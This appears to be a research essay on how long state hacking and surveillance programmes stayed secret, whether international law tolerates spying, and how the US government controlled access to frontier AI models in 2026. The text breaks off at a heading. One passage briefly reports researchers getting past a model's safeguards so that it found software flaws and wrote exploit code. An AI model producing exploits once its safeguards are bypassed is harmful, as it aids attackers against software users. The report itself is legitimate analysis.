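| Crypto AG (US, West Germany) | June 1970 | 1994 | February 2020 | 24, then 50 | Former employees; later, leaked CIA and BND histories |
| Danish cables (US, Denmark) | About 1997 | 2014 | September 2020 | 17, then 23 | Snowden; later, a Danish whistleblower |
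| Equation Group (probably US) | 2001 | February 2015 | February 2015 | 14 | Russian security company |
| Merkel's phone (US) | 2002 | October 2013 | October 2013 | 11 | Leaked NSA record |
| Stuxnet (reportedly US, Israel) | November 2007 | July 2010 | June 2012 | 3, then 5 | Computer fault and security companies; later, officials talking to the press |
| Volt Typhoon (China, which denies it) | Early 2019 | May 2023 | May 2023 | 4 | Microsoft and an official advisory |
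| Salt Typhoon (China, which denies it) | May 2020 | September 2024 | Late 2024 | 4 | Press reports and official statements |
| Belgacom (Britain) | 2010 | September 2013 | September 2013 | 3 | Email fault; then Snowden |
| SolarWinds (Russia, which denies it) | January 2019 | December 2020 | December 2020 | 2 | Security company that was also a victim |

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose software helps large organisations manage their networks. Hackers hid a back door in its updates, which about 18,000 customers installed. The United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

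The main facts about these ten programmes took a median of eight years to become public, with a range of two to 64. Measured to the first public report, the median is about seven and a half years and the longest lag is 26. None of the programmes was close to the median. Five took five years or less, and all of those were intrusions that left traces on machines. The other five took at least 11 years. All of these except the Equation Group relied on tapped cables, intercepted calls or rigged equipment, which gave the target nothing unusual to find.

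Start dates tend to move back as researchers learn more. In 2010 Stuxnet seemed to date from 2009, but an older version was already in development by November 2005, according to Symantec. Volt Typhoon was first dated to mid-2021, then to early 2019 at the latest. Choosing a later start date shortens the lag before disclosure. If the NSA added Merkel's name only when she became chancellor in 2005, the lag is eight years.

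The median also depends on which Russian case is used. American agencies say the FSB started developing the spying tool Snake in late 2003, and a German security company first described it in 2014. Using Snake instead of SolarWinds would raise the median to more than ten years.

### Insiders

Most of the American and British cases came to light through insiders. In 1972 Perry Fellwock, a former NSA analyst, described the UKUSA agreement in the American magazine Ramparts. GCHQ did not officially acknowledge it until 2006, AP reported. The papers the two governments released in 2010 end in 1956, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), so the public still cannot read the current terms.

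Edward Snowden worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton at an NSA site in Hawaii, where he copied a large archive of secret files. In May 2013 he flew to Hong Kong to meet journalists. The Guardian published the first story, about Americans' phone records, on 5 June, and he named himself four days later. The United States charged him with theft and with two offences under the Espionage Act. He flew on to Moscow, where Russia gave him asylum and, in 2022, citizenship. The House intelligence committee said in 2016 that he had taken 1.5 million documents. Journalists have published only a small part of the archive.

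Snowden's leak exposed PRISM after six years and Britain's intrusion at Belgacom after about three. How long each stayed secret therefore reflects when one contractor decided to act more than how hard the programme was to detect. Der Spiegel did not say that its record of Merkel's number came from Snowden, and the security writer Bruce Schneier suspected that a second insider had supplied it.

The tapping of Denmark's cables became known mainly through a Danish insider. According to Electrospaces' *Danish military intelligence uses XKEYSCORE to tap cables* (2020), every new defence minister signed the document that set up the cooperation with Washington, and the intelligence service, FE, kept the only copy of its agreement with the cable company in a safe. In 2014 the newspaper Information reported on a speech in Snowden's files that mentioned the partnership's work on cables. The Copenhagen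 Post's *Denmark allows NSA espionage via Danish cables* (2021) described this as an early warning.

By then an IT specialist at FE had begun to worry that the NSA was abusing the system. In 2014 an internal group that included him found no sign of abuse. He then secretly recorded his colleagues and managers for several months. The intelligence oversight board got the recordings in November 2019 and publicly criticised FE the following August. Danish newspapers worked out the rest of the story within weeks.

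Denmark then pursued people it suspected of leaking. Verfassungsblog's *Obstinate Choices* (2023) describes how the state jailed Lars Findsen, the suspended head of FE, for 71 days and charged Claus Hjort Frederiksen, a former defence minister who had confirmed on television that the agreement existed. Prosecutors dropped both cases in November 2023.

Crypto AG survived several partial exposures. In 1994 Hans Buehler, the salesman Iran had jailed, appeared on Swiss television with the engineer the company had fired, whose identity the programme hid. A year later the Baltimore Sun reported that NSA officials had visited the company in the 1970s posing as consultants, and had then introduced themselves by their real names. The company's chief executive denied on television what he knew to be true. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's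 reprint of the Washington Post investigation, reports that the CIA's historians thought his performance might have saved the operation. Only the agencies' own histories settled the matter, in 2020.

Insider leaks are more likely in a state that gives many people access to its secrets and has a press that can publish them. About 1.4 million people held American top secret clearances in 2012, roughly a third of them contractors. No comparable archive has leaked from China's Ministry of State Security or Russia's GRU.

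### Faults and security companies

In three cases the victim noticed a problem first. Belgacom's email server failed, and a computer infected with Stuxnet in Iran kept restarting. The American security company FireEye discovered the SolarWinds hack after its staff noticed that somebody had registered a second phone for logging in to an employee's account. Such problems can expose any state's hackers, but only if the victim can afford to investigate.

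Kaspersky, a security company based in Moscow, found the Equation Group by chance. Its researchers were studying Regin, the malware GCHQ had used at Belgacom, on a computer in the Middle East that several other hacking groups had also infected, and they noticed a module that belonged to none of them. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) dates the group's work to at least 2001 and perhaps 1996. The researchers counted more than 500 victims in over 30 countries, including governments, telecommunications companies, nuclear researchers and Islamic activists. They thought the true number was probably in the tens of thousands, because the malware could delete itself. For a few victims, the group had rewritten the software inside the hard drive, so its malware survived even when the owner wiped the disk.

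Kaspersky did not name a country, but it noted that the name of one tool also appeared in documents published by Der Spiegel. *Equation Group*, a Council on Foreign Relations database entry, says that many suspect a state body such as the NSA. In 2017 the US government banned Kaspersky's products from federal networks because of alleged ties to Russian intelligence, which the company denies.

A security company's nationality and customers probably influence which hackers it exposes. Fox-IT, which found Regin at Belgacom, had signed a confidentiality agreement that stopped it from warning the public. Its director, Ronald Prins, later said he had also not wanted to interfere with NSA or GCHQ operations. Western companies produce most public research on Chinese and Russian hacking, while companies in Russia and China have more reason to publish what they find about the NSA. But Symantec, an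 American company, did much of the work analysing Stuxnet, and Kaspersky, a Russian one, has published research on Russian-speaking hackers.

### Accusations by governments

Official advisories mainly expose Chinese and Russian operations, because the United States and its allies have the investigators to produce them and tend to keep quiet about one another. Governments also choose when to make their accusations. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) calls the Chinese group QTFY's intrusions undetected, but the FBI had been investigating the group for years before acting in August 2026. The US government, as the victim, therefore chose to keep at least part of this secret, perhaps so that investigators could keep watching.

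China has begun to publish accusations of its own. On 19 October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had hacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. The ministry said the NSA broke into staff members' phones from March 2022, used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers from April 2023, and later used 42 hacking tools against its networks. Power grids, phone networks and payment systems depend on accurate time, so an intruder could have been spying or preparing for later sabotage.

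The American embassy did not directly answer the accusation against the NSA, and called China the most persistent cyber threat to the United States. The accusation is plausible, because Snowden's files show that the NSA hacked many kinds of networks. But it comes from a rival intelligence service, and Chinese technicians based it partly on similarities to NSA tools that anyone could have copied after the Shadow Brokers published them. Western accusations against China also come from rivals, though in Volt Typhoon's case several companies published technical evidence of their own.

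### Leaks from China's contractors

In February 2024 somebody posted more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a hacking company in Shanghai, on the code-sharing site GitHub, including contracts, product manuals and staff chats. The company's customers included police and state security offices, and it claimed to have data from government bodies and companies in India, South Korea, Taiwan and elsewhere. *Inside Chinese hacking company's culture of influence, alcohol and sex* (Kang and Soo, 2024) describes an industry in which companies court officials over drinks and staff complain about their pay. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. They said the company's fee was $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

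The Geedge files became public in 2025, and thousands of documents said to come from the Beijing security company KnownSec appeared online that November. In a similar Russian case, the Vulkan files of 2023, an anonymous source angry about the invasion of Ukraine gave journalists thousands of pages from a Moscow contractor that built tools for Russian intelligence services.

These leaks came from contractors, so they show what a provincial police office paid for, but not why Beijing wanted a target or whether any official objected. Snowden's archive contained an agency's priorities, budgets and legal rulings, so an embarrassing American motive is much easier to document than a Chinese one. Contractors also exaggerate to win business, so a target on i-Soon's list may never have lost any data. The people who leaked the i-Soon and KnownSec files have not come forward to explain them.

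### What the ten programmes leave out

The table includes only programmes that have become public, so it understates how long secrets last. If each secret programme had a 5% chance of coming to light each year, the chance of it staying secret for *n* years would be 0.95ⁿ. About 23% of programmes would be public after five years, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. Half would still be secret after about 13.5 years.

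If 100 programmes had all begun ten years ago, about 40 would be public today, and half of those would have come out within four and a half years. Someone who looked only at those 40 would conclude that a typical secret lasts four and a half years, a third of the true figure.

Nobody knows the real chance that a secret programme will be exposed in a given year, because nobody can count the programmes that are still secret. The chance probably varies over time, since one leak like Snowden's can expose dozens of programmes in a month. Exposure may be getting faster as more companies hunt for intruders, but recent cases cannot prove it, because recent programmes can only have short lags between start and exposure. SolarWinds, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon all began in 2019 or 2020, so their lags could not yet have reached eight years.

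Two cases suggest what the table may be missing. In April 2026 researchers at the security company SentinelOne described fast16, malware that secretly altered the results of high-precision engineering calculations. Somebody had used it in 2005, two years before the first known release of Stuxnet. Paganini (2026) reports in *Fast16* that it appeared in the NSA files leaked by the Shadow Brokers and that it may be American. The researchers suspect that one of its targets was LS-DYNA, a program that Iran reportedly used in nuclear weapons work, according to SecurityWeek. If fast16 belonged in the table, its lag would be 21 years. The second case comes from the Crypto AG investigation, which found that the CIA also secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third, but the leaked histories gave no details of either.

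Because only exposed operations can be studied, secret operations look shorter and clumsier than they probably are. Mail server faults led to the discovery of the Belgacom hack, and a computer that kept restarting led to the discovery of Stuxnet, but an operation that never malfunctioned may still be running. The same bias weakens any claim that a state has held back, since it may simply have hidden its operations well.

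### Leaks favour scandal

A second bias works in the opposite direction. Leakers take risks to reveal what they consider wrong, and newspapers would rather report that a chancellor's phone was tapped than a missile engineer's. Governments publicise the foreign intrusions that most alarm their own citizens. The public record therefore probably exaggerates the share of spying that targets allies and charities, and the share of Chinese hacking that prepares for sabotage.

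The nearest public substitute for a random sample of all an agency's operations is a set of about 160,000 intercepted emails and chats that Snowden gave to the Washington Post. The newspaper reported in July 2014 that nine out of ten account holders were not the NSA's targets. Many had only written to a target or visited the same chat room. The messages also contained useful intelligence, including information that led to the capture of a bomb-maker in Pakistan. That month the privacy board PCLOB said it had found no sign that agencies were deliberately misusing Section 702.

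A neutral sample would thus probably contain more soldiers, terrorism suspects and arms dealers than the published cases do, and fewer friendly leaders. It would also contain a great many bystanders. Both sources are American, and PCLOB saw only one programme, so they give no basis for a guess about China or Russia. Even full access may not settle a dispute. Denmark's oversight board and a later commission both examined FE's secret work, and only the board found fault.

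The published record can still show what a state was willing to do, since one well-documented case is enough. The United States, for example, was willing to tap an ally's leader for years. The record is much weaker evidence of how often such things happened, because an unknown number of cases are still secret and scandals draw disproportionate attention to others.

### What the delay cost

By the time many programmes became public, the officials responsible had left office. Poul Nyrup Rasmussen, the Danish prime minister who approved the cable agreement, lost office in 2001, almost two decades before Danes could read about it. Peer Steinbrück learned in 2021 that the NSA had targeted him around the time he ran for German chancellor in 2013. Merkel was still chancellor when the NSA's surveillance of her became public, which is one reason she could demand an answer from Obama.

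Prosecutors had to work with old or incomplete evidence. Most American federal crimes have a five-year time limit, and half of the lags in the table are longer than that. In Switzerland, defence ministry staff destroyed files about Crypto between 2011 and 2014, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*. The current Swiss ministers learned of the affair only in autumn 2019. German prosecutors dropped their inquiry into Merkel's phone and, in October 2017, a wider one into American and British surveillance, according to The Local's *Prosecutors drop probe into NSA spying on Germans, citing 'lack of evidence'* (2017).

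The Belgacom investigation failed even though it began with fresh evidence. The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) recounts how police traced the stolen data to servers in several countries that had been rented under false names. One customer address in Germany was a theatre, and some of the payments came from prepaid cards bought anonymously in England. The police did not treat Snowden's documents as direct evidence because they had appeared in the press with parts blacked out. A senior prosecutor rejected asking Snowden to testify because Belgium needed American help against terrorism. The Brussels Times' *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation* reports that Belgian prosecutors also accused GCHQ of trying to sabotage the inquiry.

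Delay also gave agencies time to replace or end programmes before they were exposed. When Kaspersky described the Equation Group's main hacking platform in 2015, the group had already moved to a newer one. The CIA sold off Crypto's assets two years before the story broke in February 2020. More than a dozen countries were still using the company's equipment then and could still replace it.

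## Does the acceptance of spying make this record a poor guide?

A government caught spying usually faces little more than a protest, because governments expect one another to spy. This expectation is the espionage norm. In June 2015, after China was blamed for the theft of US government personnel records, James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, told a conference that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" and that American agencies would not have hesitated to do the same. Beijing denied any part in the theft.

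One objection to using this history to predict how great powers would behave with advanced AI is that most of their known conduct is spying, which states tolerate and no treaty forbids. Conduct that breaks no accepted rule is weak evidence that a state would break one, just as someone who drives very fast on a road without a speed limit has not shown that they would speed where there is one. On this view, the history is a poor guide to how great powers would behave after signing an AI agreement.

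### What international law forbids

No treaty bans peacetime spying in general, and some treaties depend on it. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences forbade each side to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance.

The standard reference on hacking is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017, which is not binding on states. An international group of experts wrote it at the invitation of CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated research centre. They agreed that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method used might. According to CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a minority also thought that a spying purpose could excuse some operations that would otherwise be unlawful.

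The experts thought that an agent who enters another country and loads spyware from a USB stick violates its sovereignty. *The Liberty to Spy* (Lubin, 2020) explains that a service does not do so when it listens by satellite or copies traffic that crosses its own territory. On that reading, the NSA's taps on American cables wronged no foreign state, even if they invaded people's privacy. Hacking a foreign computer from a distance is harder to classify, but most of the experts thought that copying data this way broke no rule, however serious the theft.

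Scholars had disagreed about spying long before that. In a 1962 volume of essays about the American U-2 spy plane shot down over the Soviet Union, Julius Stone described a system of "reciprocally tolerated espionage", Quincy Wright called spying illegal intervention, and Richard Falk thought it was "tolerated but illegal".

Navarrete and Buchan (2019), in *Out of the Legal Wilderness*, argue that intrusive spying is illegal. International law bars a state from acting on another's territory without consent. Long practice can create an exception to this rule, but only if states act openly and believe they have a legal right to do so. No exception has formed for spying, because spies work in secret and governments that are caught tend to deny the operation or refuse to comment rather than claim a right to it. The argument is convincing for agents who cross a border. But Navarrete and Buchan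 accept that listening from one's own territory is lawful, and that states are still debating how sovereignty applies to remote hacking.

A Canadian judge took a similar view in 2008 and refused to let the country's security intelligence service spy abroad, because the intrusion would infringe other states' sovereignty. In 2015 Canada's parliament changed the law so that judges could approve such warrants regardless of foreign law.

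Lubin thinks states have a limited right to spy. A state may spy, but its target need not tolerate the spying and may catch and jail the spies. His main reason is that there is no world police force or shared intelligence service, so governments need their own information to see threats coming. The right covers only spying that serves national security or international stability and cooperation. Lubin considers it an abuse to spy for personal or corporate gain, to help commit an unlawful act, or to exploit a former colony. By this standard, the NSA and GCHQ would have to explain how watching the heads of aid organisations served either aim.

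The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, a binding treaty that all four great powers have joined, restricts spying from embassies. It requires diplomats to obey the host country's laws and to use their embassy only for proper diplomatic work. In a 2024 statement Austria read this as a ban on using embassies for unlawful surveillance, according to Just Security's *Austria’s Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law*. If the NSA listened to Merkel's phone from the embassy in Berlin, the United States probably broke the treaty, which also protects its own diplomats. But embassy spying is so common that governments treat it as part of the espionage norm. In 1980 the International Court of Justice told Iran, which had accused American diplomats of spying, that the proper remedy was to expel them.

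### Whether hacking breaches sovereignty

Legal disagreements about remote hacking are usually about sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. Some lawyers consider sovereignty a rule that a state can break just by entering a foreign network, while others consider it only the principle behind narrower rules, such as the ban on coercing another state.

Britain holds the narrower view. Wright (2018), in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, the first speech by a British minister on the subject, said that hacking a foreign network without consent broke no separate rule of sovereignty. Braverman (2022), a later attorney general, distinguished unlawful coercion from states' "routine and legitimate information-gathering" in *International Law in Future Frontiers*.

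France's defence ministry had taken nearly the opposite position in 2019, stating in a paper reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)* that any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems breaches French sovereignty. Read literally, this could cover a hack that only copied files. On that reading, GCHQ's intrusion at Belgacom would have been unlawful if the company had been French, whereas under Britain's approach it would not have broken a rule of sovereignty in any country.

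The UN talks that ended in 2025 did not settle whether sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right. In *International law*, a chapter for the UN's disarmament research institute, Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) report that all members agreed that sovereignty applies to what states do with digital technology. France, Japan, Brazil, South Africa and others also called it a binding rule, but Israel and others did not want the talks to decide the question.

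Few governments have taken a public position on spying. Just Security found that by 2024 more than 30 had published statements on how international law applies to hacking, but most did not mention spying. Canada, New Zealand and the United States argued that international law does not regulate pure spying. Austria and Costa Rica thought it could violate sovereignty, and China said that no state should do it. The African Union, which represents 55 states, considers any unauthorised access to computers on another state's territory unlawful. Counting Britain, at least four of the Five Eyes have a permissive view of the law, which serves their interests because they are so good at spying. China's position serves its interests less well, since other states accuse it of the kind of hacking it condemns.

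American lawyers have also extended the tolerance of spying to other operations. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a 2020 speech quoted by CCDCOE that many states had stayed silent about publicly known intrusions, so nobody could conclude that international law forbade all of them. He called traditional espionage "a useful analogue" for judging military cyber operations, including those meant to disrupt an opponent's hackers. The American government is stricter about physical intrusion. In 2023 Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said that a Chinese balloon over the United States had violated its sovereignty and international law, according to Just Security. China said the balloon was gathering weather data.

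The claim that states accept spying fairly describes how they behave. It is weaker as a statement of law, because governments have not agreed whether remote hacking is lawful, and those that call it lawful include some of the most skilled hackers.

### Ten cases sorted

If most of the record is accepted spying, little should remain without it. The table sorts ten of the cases by what the operation did and whom it targeted. Accepted spying means copying information mainly from governments or about people in politics. Disputed spying means watching allies, private companies or aid organisations. An operation falls outside the espionage norm if it caused damage, prepared for damage or spread out of control.

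| Operation | State accused | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | United States, West Germany | Accepted spying | Read governments' messages |
| SolarWinds | Russia, which denies it | Accepted spying | Copied data, partly from government agencies |
| Salt Typhoon | China, which denies it | Accepted spying | Took call records and politicians' messages |
| Merkel's phone | United States | Disputed spying | Targeted an ally's leader |
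| Belgacom | Britain | Disputed spying | Hacked a company in an allied country |
| Aid organisations | United States, Britain | Disputed spying | Targeted groups with no evident link to a threat |
| Stuxnet | United States, Israel (neither has acknowledged it) | Outside the norm | Destroyed machinery |
| Ukraine blackout, 2015 | Russia, which denies it | Outside the norm | Cut off civilians' electricity |
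| NotPetya | Russia, which denies it | Outside the norm | Destroyed data and spread worldwide |
| Volt Typhoon | China, which denies it | Outside the norm | Apparently prepared to disrupt water and power |

Some of these cases could be classified differently, because Crypto's owners also read the messages of NATO allies, and Salt Typhoon took the call records of people with no political role. States sometimes punish accepted spying too. In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, partly because of SolarWinds.

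Sabotage is easier to judge. Braverman named cutting off power to homes as an example of unlawful coercion, so the attack on Ukraine's grid fails even Britain's permissive test. She also described NotPetya as indiscriminate. The first *Tallinn Manual*'s expert group considered Stuxnet a use of force, which the UN Charter generally forbids. *Pragmatism and Principle* (Forcese, 2016) explains that a tolerance for spying does not cover such operations, because international law has few rules about collecting information but already forbids much of what saboteurs do, whether or not they do it in secret.

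Volt Typhoon is the hardest to classify. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a European study based on 34 interviews, proposes seven warning signs that an operation has gone beyond what states should tolerate. One is placing malware or keeping access in civilian infrastructure in order to disrupt it later. The study treats Volt Typhoon as more aggressive than political espionage and lists it under this sign, along with the implants that the United States reportedly placed in Russia's power grid. It argues that the hackers' only possible purpose in American utilities was later disruption. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the group also stole documents useful for ordinary spying.

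The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that its experts could not agree whether merely placing malware in a foreign system violates sovereignty. Austria appears to think it does. If China and the United States both keep access to each other's infrastructure and neither faces serious consequences, prepositioning could become something else great powers expect of one another. Someone who thinks this has already happened would move Volt Typhoon to the disputed group.

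Removing the accepted spying leaves seven cases, which still involve all four great powers. Removing the disputed spying as well leaves four, or three without Volt Typhoon, and none of them involves Britain. The country has a National Cyber Force that can carry out offensive operations, but no case covered here involves Britain sabotaging another country in peacetime.

The remaining cases are few but serious. If the attributions are right, Russia was willing to cut off civilians' power, the United States was willing to destroy another country's machinery, and China prepared to do something similar. Spying probably makes up a far larger share of what these states do than the six in ten cases it accounts for here, because agencies collect information every day and sabotage is rare. The objection therefore holds for most of the record, but not for these acts.

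### When no enforceable rule applies

Even the accepted spying is useful evidence about how an AI club with no outside check would behave. The best guide to its members' conduct is how they have acted before in similar conditions. Signals intelligence created such conditions by giving a few states a power that the law did not clearly restrict and that their targets could seldom resist.

The great powers were also partly responsible for the lack of rules. The United States refused Germany a no-spy agreement and, with Britain, helped weaken the UN resolution on privacy. When a powerful state blocks a rule, the absence of that rule is part of the evidence about how the state behaves.

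Stone's phrase about reciprocal tolerance fitted the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each spy on the other. It fits less well where only one side has the capability. The governments that bought rigged Crypto machines could not have accepted a practice they did not know about, and most could not have done the same to Washington. But weaker states do spy when they can. In November 2013, two months after Brazil's president condemned American spying in a UN speech, her government acknowledged that its agents had watched foreign diplomats in Brazil, including Americans, a decade earlier. So weaker states seem to accept spying in general, but this does not mean they accept being the only ones who cannot do it.

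Besides the apparent breach of the Vienna Convention, the record includes other conduct that broke accepted rules or promises. China returned to stealing commercial secrets within about three years of promising to stop. The G20, which includes all four great powers, endorsed the same commitment in November 2015, but according to CCDCOE the prevailing legal opinion is that it has not become binding law. Russia's hackers attacked Ukraine's grid despite the UN norms that protect infrastructure. Nobody outside the accused state could enforce any of these commitments, although American pressure may have helped China keep its promise for a while.

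### Whether a treaty would make the difference

Defenders of an AI club can reply that a treaty would change its members' behaviour. The members would have signed a text that defined a breach, and might have agreed to admit inspectors. No such treaty covered spying, so the history of arms control is a better guide.

The record of arms treaties is mixed, but verification seems to help. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons under inspection, finishing in July 2023. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. Inspections under the 1987 treaty on American and Soviet missiles ended in 2001, and American intelligence agencies believe that Russia began testing a banned missile later that decade. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. This does not prove that inspections had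 kept Russia to the treaty, since a state can hide a weapon from inspectors who only visit agreed sites. Russia had declared all its chemical weapons destroyed before the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, which Britain blames on Russia and Russia denies carrying out.

These cases may also make treaties look more effective than they are. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often keep agreements because they sign ones that require little of them. A government that accepts inspectors may already have decided to give up the weapon, so its compliance would not show that a treaty could restrain a government that wanted to keep using AI against others.

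Most arms agreements between great powers bound rivals who could rearm if the other side cheated. Promises to weaker states lack that protection. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the agreement gave Ukraine no way to enforce the promise.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest existing model for a club. It recognises the four great powers and France as nuclear-armed states. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections of their nuclear material. The five nuclear-armed states promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but no inspector checks whether they do, and all five still have nuclear weapons. The treaty has probably helped to limit the number of nuclear-armed states, so it has restrained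 outsiders more than it has disarmed the club. An AI treaty built the same way would leave the club's use of AI against others about as unchecked as its spying has been.

The objection still holds for a club whose members accept binding limits on how they treat outsiders and let someone else check their compliance. A long history of spying on allies would be poor evidence that such a club would cheat, and the few cases of sabotage would show only that some members had been willing to do serious harm when nobody could stop them.

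## What the record predicts about a few states holding frontier AI

In June 2026 the United States began deciding which foreigners could use the most capable American models, though no treaty has established a group of states that controls frontier AI. Its actions since then are more direct evidence of how states holding frontier AI would behave than decades of spying are, but they cover only one government and half a year.

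### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, so the company offered it only to a small number of organisations for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

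*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter cited the danger that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would exploit the models. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it find several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested, including a Chinese one, could write the same code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the order kept little from Chinese or Russian spies while cutting off companies in allied countries.

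The legal basis for the order was also new. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order made no exception for allies. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said others can unplug the infrastructure they control. At a G7 summit in France a few days later, President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous but called its reaction "strictly nationalist",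 Newsday (2026) reported. He asked the Americans to share the technology and promised more money for French AI in case they did not.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so the exemption did not help allied governments. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of American organisations. In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and fix security weaknesses, contribute to standards for later models and tell the US government about malicious use, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

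The controls lasted 18 days, which suggests officials were reacting to one alarm and had no settled plan to keep AI from their allies. But they didn't consult those allies, who had no way to appeal.

### Who got access afterwards

The government continued to influence later releases. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials wanted OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners before releasing it more widely. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC article republished by ChinaTechNews, reported that the administration was now deciding which companies could have the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for the most capable models but did not publish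 it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still could not tell whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Britain had unusual early access to leading models because its AI Security Institute tests them before release. In April, Britain's counterparts to the NSA had access to an early version of Mythos through the institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although comparable American bodies had access to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes it as the first major model to be released without going through the institute. The EU's cybersecurity agency was just starting to test the older Mythos 5, after months of talks.

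A possible reason emerged in October, when The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the British institute new models before release, and had since withdrawn the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The request cannot be the whole explanation, because in the same weeks OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

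In November the United States began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it fears that the chips will end up in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The same week, the Financial Times reported that the United States and eight partners had agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, 2026). The United States is sorting other countries into groups, but no published agreement gives even the favoured ones a right to the best AI models.

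### The Pentagon, the NSA and Anthropic

The American government also wanted to use the models itself as it saw fit. In January 2026, while negotiating a $200 million contract with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March the government declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it had used for China's Huawei. By May the Pentagon had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to TechSpot.

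Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a national security directive on 5 June required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their products. TechSpot reports that a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one version of the supply chain label in March, but an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon's blacklist stand in April.

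The Pentagon did accept some limits when it agreed to safety clauses that OpenAI added to its contract after a public backlash, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. But the surveillance limit that Anthropic fought for protected people inside the United States, so it would not have helped a Brazilian in Brazil even if the company had won.

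The NSA, part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic endangered national security. The Financial Times reported in June that the agency was using the model "for offensive cyber operations", with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers inside the agency to adapt it. One person close to the arrangement said it would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The newspaper's sources did not establish whether the agency had used the model in a live operation. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

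The export order then disrupted the NSA's own work. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that some analysts had learned they would lose the model, though the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. An American official said the agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to test them, had also lost access because their permission came through Project Glasswing. In the past the NSA owned its best tools or could compel companies to help, but here it depended on a product that one company ran and whose supply another government department could interrupt.

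### A Chinese campaign run on an American model

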